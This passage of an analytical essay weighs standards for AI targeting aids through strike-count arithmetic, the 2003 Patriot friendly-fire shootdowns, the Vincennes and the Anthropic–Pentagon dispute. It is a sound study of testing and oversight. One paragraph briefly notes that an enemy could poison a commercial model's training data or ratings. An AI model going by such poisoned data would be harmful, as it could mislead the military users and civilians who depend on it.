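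Some software for protecting civilians already exists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that makes operators check each proposed target against the no-strike list and other records of schools, hospitals and homes. Another tool can use AI to detect civilians moving nearby. But the customer chooses the search radius, the records and the number of checks, so a military in a hurry can keep the checking to a minimum. Lewis and Ilachinski found no militaries that were seeking equipment in order to protect civilians. Armed forces bought precision bombs to hit targets more effectively, and any benefit to civilians was a side effect. This is the weak point in Horowitz's argument from incentives, because a weapon can do what its owners want and still kill the wrong people fairly often.

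### The cost of waiting

Defenders of the comparative standard also argue that delay kills people. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners of the air campaign against the Islamic State in Syria told him that approval for a target could take more than 45 days, because commanders could strike some targets only if they were certain that no civilians would be harmed. Software that checked for civilians in minutes might provide much of that assurance. If it already checked more reliably than the staff, each month of further testing would also lead to deaths that no investigator would count.

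The argument is serious, but Deptula's examples only partly support it. He blames policy for the delays and says intelligence and technology were not the limiting factor. A faster program would have helped only if it had persuaded commanders to relax the rules or made them more certain. Waiting can also turn out well. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when insurgents in a town ambushed an American convoy. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed the buildings but held back for fear of killing civilians. Fifteen minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions.

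The argument from delay is much stronger where people are too slow. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two hypothetical cases from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. In the other, a laser protects sleeping soldiers from drones. A machine doesn't have to be very good to beat the existing system in either case, and a mistake in space is unlikely to hit a civilian. Both cases are very different from using software to recommend buildings in a city as targets.

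The Pentagon has made speed official policy. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memorandum in which Hegseth tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, but Hegseth doesn't define the term or estimate either risk. He also orders monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI. The Navy has adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

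The memorandum does not mention civilian harm. An earlier Pentagon strategy, which Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* quotes, had at least promised that AI could reduce civilian casualties. The new policy is also looser than the comparative standard. Horowitz would hold a system back until it was as good as the old one, but Hegseth sets no such condition.

### When a better aid causes more harm

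Horowitz asks whether a system is better at hitting "a specific target". A campaign has many targets, and an aid can change how many of them a force attacks. The total can be written as:

expected wrongful harm = number of strikes × chance that a strike is wrong × harm per wrong strike

A wrong strike here is one on people or objects that were not lawful targets. Harm can be any measure, such as civilian deaths. The comparative standard, as Horowitz applies it, covers the second term and sometimes the third. Lewis and Ilachinski separate the number of harmful incidents from the rate per strike for much the same reason. They report that both fell in Afghanistan after commanders changed their tactics.

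Suppose staff using the existing system plan 100 strikes and 5 per cent are wrong. A new aid cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, but it also speeds up planning so much that the force can carry out 1,000 strikes in the same time.

| | Strikes | Chance that a strike is wrong | Wrong strikes | Valid strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| New aid, same number of strikes | 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 |
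| New aid, ten times as many | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 |

The new aid easily passes the comparative test by cutting the error rate from 5 to 2 per cent, but wrong strikes rise from 5 to 20 because the number of strikes grows from 100 to 1,000. If the harm per wrong strike stays the same, total harm quadruples. At the new error rate, total harm falls only if there are fewer than 250 strikes. For 1,000 strikes to do no more harm than the original 100, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent.

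A tenfold rise in strikes is plausible. By Sankar's figures for Maven, and assuming 40-hour weeks, the work of planning 1,000 strikes fell from about 4,000 hours to 4. Staff time has therefore largely stopped being the limit, although aircraft, bombs and targets will run out before strikes multiply a thousandfold. Crootof notes more generally that AI lets an operator engage more targets and can multiply accidents along with them. The analogy with cars is weakest here. Taxis with two-fifths of human drivers' crash rate would cause four times as many crashes if people travelled ten times as far, but nobody expects Waymo to increase travel that much.

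The formula leaves out bystanders who die in strikes on valid targets, and their number can also rise. A Washington Post investigation cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that Israel used AI tools to generate new targets in Gaza after it had exhausted its pre-war list. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each senior Hamas operative from 1 to 15. A more accurate aid would not have offset that increase. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these decisions comply with the law.

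Defenders of the standard can reply that the war would have required 1,000 strikes anyway. At the old error rate, 50 of them would have been wrong, so the new aid prevents 30 wrong strikes. This reply is good when the enemy's actions determine how many strikes are needed. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, and no commander could answer an invasion by striking only a hundred. But the reply is weak if the Post is right that software supplied the targets that kept the strikes going in Gaza. The comparison therefore has to include an estimate of how many strikes the force would have made without the aid.

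A bolder reply is that the extra strikes are justified because they shorten the war or destroy weapons that would have killed more people. That is possible. With the new aid, going from 100 strikes to 1,000 adds 18 wrong strikes and 882 valid ones. If each wrong strike kills four civilians, the additional valid strikes must prevent at least 72 deaths, or about one for every twelve strikes, and more if they also kill bystanders. Planners usually attack the most important targets first, so the additional valid strikes probably achieve less, on average, than the first 98.

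This reply works only if the military can show what the additional targets were, what they would have done if left alone, and why fewer strikes would not have achieved the same result. A count of targets, such as the 13,000 in 38 days that Stanley gave for Iran, is not evidence of any of this. The military could also adopt the new aid and keep to 100 strikes, 2 of them wrong. The other 18 wrong strikes would result from a decision to strike more often, which the aid's lower error rate does not justify.

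## The view that crew and machine must be judged together: the Patriot shootdowns

A wrong-strike rate of 2 per cent for a new aid means little unless testers measured it with the people who will use the aid. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and other air defences for more than 35 years, thinks the US Army largely skipped that measurement. He argues that the Army should have judged the reliability of crew and machine together, as one system. A program that is safe with a crew that catches its occasional mistakes can be dangerous with one that accepts whatever appears on the screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

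His main evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot can fire by itself, but in manual mode it works like a targeting aid, because a soldier has to decide whether to believe the computer's label. Several official inquiries published at least a summary of what went wrong.

### A firing mode designed for nuclear war

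The Army calls Patriot's manual mode semi-automatic and its auto-fire mode automatic. These modes are at steps five and six of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), but they give the operator very different jobs. Hawley and his co-authors warn that people who move from operating a machine to supervising it tend to lose track of the situation, and that their skills fade.

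A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot covers lower airspace, which friendly jets also use. Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's algorithms were too "brittle" for this airspace, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

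In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through every step of an engagement. The Army was convinced afterwards that the mode had worked, though later estimates of the share of Iraqi missiles that Patriot had hit ranged from 70 per cent to nearly zero. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against routine use of automatic mode, but by his account he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced crew training and used less experienced crews.

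UPI (2003) describes another warning, a 1988 exercise in which the organisers jammed radios and IFF signals. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time, compared with 6 per cent of the time once IFF was working again. A 1993 test also produced high levels of simulated fratricide (attacks on one's own side).

One simulation suggested that if crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide would fall by 86 per cent without any additional enemy aircraft getting through. The delay would help because friendly aircraft that left their expected routes did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while enemy aircraft stayed off those routes for at least 90. But crews cannot wait 60 seconds to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule is useful only if they can tell aircraft from missiles, which they could not do in 2003.

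### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As one of the Tornados began to descend, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

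The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors, beginning with the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. These were based on weapons from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war.

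The Tornado's IFF did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The airmen had no way of knowing, because this kind of failure did not set off the cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, which might have identified the Tornado if the fault had not disabled it too, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

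The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to show them what else was flying and could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) points out that identifying friendly aircraft therefore depended on one signal between two machines. Headquarters could have told the crew over the radio to narrow the missile criteria by hand, but it didn't. McCarthy also notes that both crews were mistaken about IFF. The airmen thought theirs was working, and the soldiers thought Mode 4 would be enough to identify any friendly aircraft.

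Sources disagree about how long the soldiers had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley says less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. The longer figure may be measured from when the track first appeared and the shorter one from when the software classified it, but that is a guess. The British board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. A crew with different training might therefore have saved the aircraft if they had a minute, but if they had less than ten seconds, its safety would have depended almost entirely on decisions that other people had made weeks or years earlier.

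### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. These matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to the official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

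There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, both batteries' errors had the same cause, so the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

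The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the first launcher to become ready would fire. Two missiles took off. Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to White's aircraft, which was nearby. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and died six seconds later.

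Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the official summary, quoted in a reposted NBC story (NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*), the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. This fits Hawley's version better. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was hindsight, and Central Command announced it would discipline nobody.

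The F/A-18 shootdown is Hawley's best evidence, because the safeguard put a human decision back into the process and the aircraft was lost anyway. The director gave the order "ready" to have the launchers prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode, so they fired. The launchers worked as designed, and the order would have been harmless in manual mode. Testers who examined the equipment and the director separately could easily have passed both.

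The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a joint campaign, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights

Patriot's record in Iraq looks terrible or excellent depending on the denominator. US batteries carried out 11 engagements, of which 9 were against missiles and 2 hit friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. (Ding counts 3 in 12, or 25 per cent, by including an American F-16 whose pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to him.)

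The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft) during the 30-day campaign. The two shootdowns therefore amount to about 1 in 20,500 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

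The formula for precision connects the two rates. Suppose the nine missiles are the real targets and each sortie is a non-target. The base rate is then 9 in 41,009, or 0.022 per cent. The detection rate is 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 0.0049 per cent:

precision = 0.00022 ÷ (0.00022 + 0.000049) ≈ 0.82

So 82 per cent of the engagements were against enemy missiles and 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. The share was this high despite a tiny false-alarm rate because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The table applies the same error rates to two invented raids, changing only what is in the sky.

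| | Enemy missiles | Friendly sorties | Friendly aircraft hit | Share of engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| Heavy raid, same air traffic | 900 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Heavy raid, little air traffic | 900 | 1,000 | 0.05 on average | 0.005% |

In a heavy raid, the same system with the same faults would hit hundreds of missiles for every friendly aircraft, and hesitating would be much more dangerous. The board concluded that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system with operators who trust the software, but that this combination was a poor match for Iraq. Hawley agrees. He thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary against large numbers of incoming missiles, because people who insisted on checking each one would be overwhelmed.

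The figure of 1 in 20,500 is rough, because two accidents are too few to establish a rate with much confidence. Many sorties also never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher. But one flight could pass several batteries. The coalition had about 60, and if each had tracked every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for a mistake, enough for an error rate of one in a million to cause two or three accidents. The rate might also change in a heavy raid, when more radars would be following more objects.

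The base rate was even lower for anti-radiation missiles, the category the Tornado was mistakenly placed in. Iraq fired none at ground forces, so every such warning was false, however good the software might have been at recognising a real one. The missing IFF reply was weak evidence of a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder wouldn't reply either and was far more likely to be there. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were targeting aircraft at all, when no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war.

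Compared with no missile defence, Patriot's nine interceptions probably saved more lives than the three that Patriot took, since a single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in 1991. A supporter of the comparative standard might therefore say that Patriot passed. But the Army could also have had Patriot with narrower criteria, loaded codes and a crew that knew what "ready" would do. These changes could have prevented the deaths without letting a ballistic missile through.

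### Why nobody caught the mistakes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. In their model, the shootdowns trace back to decisions made long before the war.

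Hawley's account starts with the designers, who automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the testers' findings never reached the training courses. Instead, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled the key positions. By 2003, crews had little reason to doubt the software's classifications and little practice in checking them. Hawley calls the result automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments, but he puts most of the blame on the institution, writing that the operators did more or less what the Army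 had trained them to do.

The most serious failure in this account is an assumption. The Army knew that the software misclassified tracks and expected operators to compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. A simple formula shows how much depended on that:

chance of firing on a friendly aircraft = chance that the software misclassifies it × chance that the crew misses the error

Suppose the software misclassifies one friendly flight in 2,000, or about 20 in 41,000 flights. A crew that catches nine in ten of these errors will fire on two friendly aircraft, a crew that catches half will fire on ten, and a crew that never questions the software will fire on all 20. The software is equally accurate in each case, so testing it alone could not reveal the difference between these crews. A crew's ability to catch errors also depends on how much time it has, what else it can see, and whether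 a neighbouring battery has just reported the same false track.

Nobody has published the real numbers, but people evidently did catch some errors. Robert Riggs, a reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, investigated the shootdowns for CBS-11 News (2004). In an account preserved by the AI Incident Database, he recalled that the system showed incoming ballistic missiles where there were friendly aircraft, or sometimes nothing at all. He was once in a command post where everyone was staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If such scares were common, the crews were better at catching errors than the two shootdowns suggest, and the software was worse, but it is impossible to tell without a count of near misses.

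### The repairs and the next test

The inquiries led to changes in the aircraft, the software and the crews. Britain decided to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which had performed badly in many exercises, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted Patriot operators to have more control and to train on confusing scenarios with surprises. Hawley's team made similar recommendations about control and expertise.

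The Army put many of the technical changes into a new version of the software, Post-Deployment Build 6. It also added a larger command post to the battalion, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should run an air battle. After months of preparation, a unit tried out the new software and command post in an operational test.

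Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents in the test, and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were similar to those in Iraq and "still all-too-frequent". But the unit had completed its training courses without reaching the required standard, so the test can't show how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the soldiers. It does show that the soldiers and software together were not ready, and the Army's own evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than current training provided. Even so, the request to release the software contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments.

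Part of the reason was that testers classified soldiers' performance as a matter of support, separate from the performance of the system. When testers found a fault in the equipment, the programme office had to produce a plan to fix it, but when they found a fault in the training, they could only inform the commands responsible, not require a plan. Problems with the crew were therefore much easier to postpone than problems with the machine, even when both caused the same accident.

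By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and begun teaching trainees to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Faulty radios or faulty procurement

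Investigators for Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, so in one sense the broken transponder caused the accident.

But transponders were bound to fail sometimes. In the 1988 exercise, losing IFF and radio raised the simulated fratricide rate from 6 to 50 per cent, so the Army had known for 15 years how badly its crews did without them. IFF also explains much less about the F/A-18 shootdown. White was flying with another F/A-18, which should have had its own transponder, and a ghost track has no transponder to query.

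Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. In a "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and ordinary users try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing controls, hides faults that users would have noticed early, and leaves known faults in place. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, because it had already spent the money.

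Ding's explanation shows well why the classification fault survived so long. Hawley largely agrees with it, and himself complains of an "irreversible waterfall". They differ more on the value of training. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. Whether that is true for the Tornado depends on whether the crew had ten seconds or a minute. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because a director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode would have given a different order. The purchasing process can also hardly be a sufficient explanation for the disasters, since the Pentagon typically bought software this way and most of it was not involved in one.

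### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

Comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system offers a partial check on Hawley's view, because Aegis has much the same automatic functions but the Navy runs it differently. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

| | Patriot (Army, around 2003) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand or automatically | By hand or automatically, under rules that the crew switches on |
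| Firing with approval | Software ranks threats, operator engages | The same |
| Automatic fire | Fires unless an operator stops it | The same |
| Official preference | Automatic mode by default | Decisions by sailors, even with automatic functions on |
| People involved | Two in a van, linked to a battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system | IFF may well be faulty |
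| Best-known error | Crews accepted false tracks and labels | Crew misread correct data |

Organisation cannot be the whole answer, because it did not protect Aegis from this sort of mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing far more people than died in the Patriot shootdowns.

Aegis was mostly right that day. According to Kahn and colleagues, it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack, reported a military aircraft in descent. This conflicts with Crootof's account, in which Aegis labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Crootof's account suggests that the crew trusted the machine too much, whereas Kahn and colleagues' account suggests that they paid it too little attention. Ding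 reports that the Navy's official investigation also found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the altitude, which favours Kahn and colleagues' account.

Accurate data can still be hard to use. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam and was an engineer at the contractor, had pressed for an indicator of climb or descent in the 1970s and ended up shouting at his boss about it.

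A change of track number may also have misled the crew. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. When the crew later asked about track 4474, that number belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. If so, they received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner, which would explain why several of them thought the airliner was descending.

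The Vincennes case counts against the view that the Patriot shootdowns show a need for more human control. The ship had more people in the process, a more sceptical tradition and about four minutes to decide, yet its crew made the worse mistake. CNA (2018), Lewis and Ilachinski's organisation, also disputes the belief that human control over the trigger is a cure-all. The Navy's approach has not prevented errors since. In December 2024 another cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the shootdown.

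Hawley's wider claim fits the Vincennes case fairly well. Aegis would have done well in a test that compared its tracks with the true positions of aircraft, and most of the crew might have done well in a test of their knowledge. Only a realistic trial of the crew using that display under pressure could have shown that they might confuse a climb with a descent. The actual test of Aegis was a poor substitute for such a trial. Government auditors found that threats came from a predictable direction and that crews could often guess when one was due.

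### What adequate training would mean

Hawley's own evidence suggests that his standard is hard to meet. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, training can only help so much. Removing the crew is not a solution while the software is still brittle, and a battery under full manual control would be too slow to stop ballistic missiles. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" and expects automated weapons to stay there for the foreseeable future.

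Hawley would still allow such weapons on three conditions. Crews must learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. They must have long practice on difficult cases. Developers must also try the system with real users while they can still change the design. These conditions are sensible, but none of them sets a pass mark, and Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. His argument also relies partly on hindsight. He did warn the Army in 1992, but he says his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur and very weak at predicting when or how often.

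For a targeting aid, his approach would apply the comparative standard to teams of people and machines. To judge the launcher-finding software, testers would have ordinary officers and analysts use it at the pace of a real campaign, with as many harmless lorries for every launcher as they would meet in the field. The testers would include cases the software was known to get wrong and count how many false nominations the staff approved. They would then give the same images to a team using the existing system. If the team with the new software approved more wrong targets than the other team, the software would fail, however accurate it was on its own.

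Such a trial is slow and expensive, and its result applies only to the version that the team used. This was a smaller problem for Patriot because its rules changed only every few years, so a crew could in principle have learned how the system behaved. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, officers who use a language model in Maven may get a different one before they have learned when to distrust the previous one.

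## The view that large models must meet a fixed standard first

Hawley's approach still compares the new software with the existing system. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks this is the wrong test for a large general-purpose model. She argues that such a model should first meet the rules engineers apply to reactors, aircraft and other systems that can kill people, no matter how poor the existing system is.

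### Where the threshold comes from

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces these rules to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how much harm a technology may do, and gave the public, through its representatives and regulators, the job of deciding how much to tolerate. That decision sets a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that it would kill a given person, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

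Starr didn't need to compare a reactor's safety with a person's, because no person can do a reactor's job. A targeting aid does do a person's job, but Khlaaf and West still reject the comparison. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system causes while doing its job, not how well it does the job. They add that AI fails in ways that are unlike people's and harder to predict, so equal error rates may not mean equal danger. The second argument is stronger, because the first separates performance from harm, and in targeting an error such as mistaking a fuel tanker for a launcher is both poor performance and the cause of the harm.

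Engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. Suppose the function checks proposed targets against records of schools and hospitals, and 50 of 1,000 targets are protected sites.

| Safety integrity level | Chance that the check fails when needed | Protected sites that get through, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
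| 1 | 1–10% | 0.5–5 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 0.05–0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 0.005–0.05 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 0.0005–0.005 |

If identifying vehicles counted as a protective function, Maven, which identifies roughly 60 per cent correctly, would fall well short of level 1, while analysts who misidentify 8 vehicles in 100 would only just reach it.

Khlaaf and West do not propose a threshold for targeting aids, and existing rules do not supply one. They cite Military Standard 882E as a source of accepted thresholds, but it mostly specifies who must sign off on a risk. Starr's figure doesn't apply either, because it was meant for citizens who got electricity in return for the risk and could vote on it. Families living beside an Iranian base get no benefit and cannot vote on the risk. Khlaaf and West say governments would have to decide "to whom safety is afforded".

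### What the rules demand

A developer uses a safety case to show that a system meets its threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment, so the developer needs to define the system's use. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no test for a generic vehicle. "Helps the intelligence staff" is too vague to certify, but testers could assess a system that "finds lorry-mounted launchers in daytime satellite images of desert, for an analyst with two minutes per image".

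Engineers derive requirements from that use, and they must be able to trace each one to the parts of the system that meet it and the tests that check it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this record should cover a model's whole development, including its training data and the people who labelled it. It argues that commercial models cannot meet this standard, because developers train them on vast amounts of web text and pay many people to rate their answers, and nobody can fully document where the text and ratings came from. An enemy could plant harmful examples on web pages or give corrupt ratings. A model that the Pentagon built for itself might be easier to trace, but it could still be inaccurate.

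Engineers also list the ways the system can fail and work out what each failure would cause. In a fault tree, for example, they start with an accident, such as a strike on a tanker, and work back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They then need evidence that a safeguard works for each hazard. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies instead offer general benchmarks and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. An officer can learn very little from a high score on puzzles about the risk of a strike on a tanker.

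The analysis has to follow errors from one program into the next. According to Khlaaf and West, Israeli forces in Gaza used large models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic, and the results may have gone into other targeting systems. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians nearby from mobile-phone data, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. If five steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, and no step catches another's errors, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time.

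Khlaaf and colleagues suspect that nobody can make commercial models secure enough for military use. If they are right, their standard amounts to a ban for now. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data looks much too strong in late 2026. But their argument doesn't depend on it, because there may be no evidence about the hazard in question even for a very capable model.

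### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known attempt to hold a large model back on grounds of reliability came from its maker, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

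Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February. He wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. Amodei gave no threshold or test results. He also compared such weapons unfavourably with the judgment of professional troops, so his position relied partly on a fixed standard and partly on a comparison.

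Amodei's objection applied only to weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely". His statement also lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses. Two days later, the campaign against Iran was under way, and Central Command reportedly used Claude in it to identify targets. Amodei did not say how reliable a model had to be to identify targets.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic's restrictions were irrational. He told a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek that Anthropic offered an exception when he described a Chinese hypersonic missile, and another when he described a drone swarm. "Exceptions doesn't work," he said, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He wanted "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". In a court declaration, he said that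 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

Michael has a point about the phone call, since a commander can't ring a supplier when a missile is 90 seconds away. But he was talking about the reliability of the supplier, while Amodei was talking about the reliability of the model. "All lawful use" settles who decides, but not whether the model works, because the law of war sets no minimum accuracy. Like Michael, Khlaaf and West don't think technologists, presumably including Anthropic, should decide how much risk of death is acceptable. But they would give that decision to public bodies rather than the customer.

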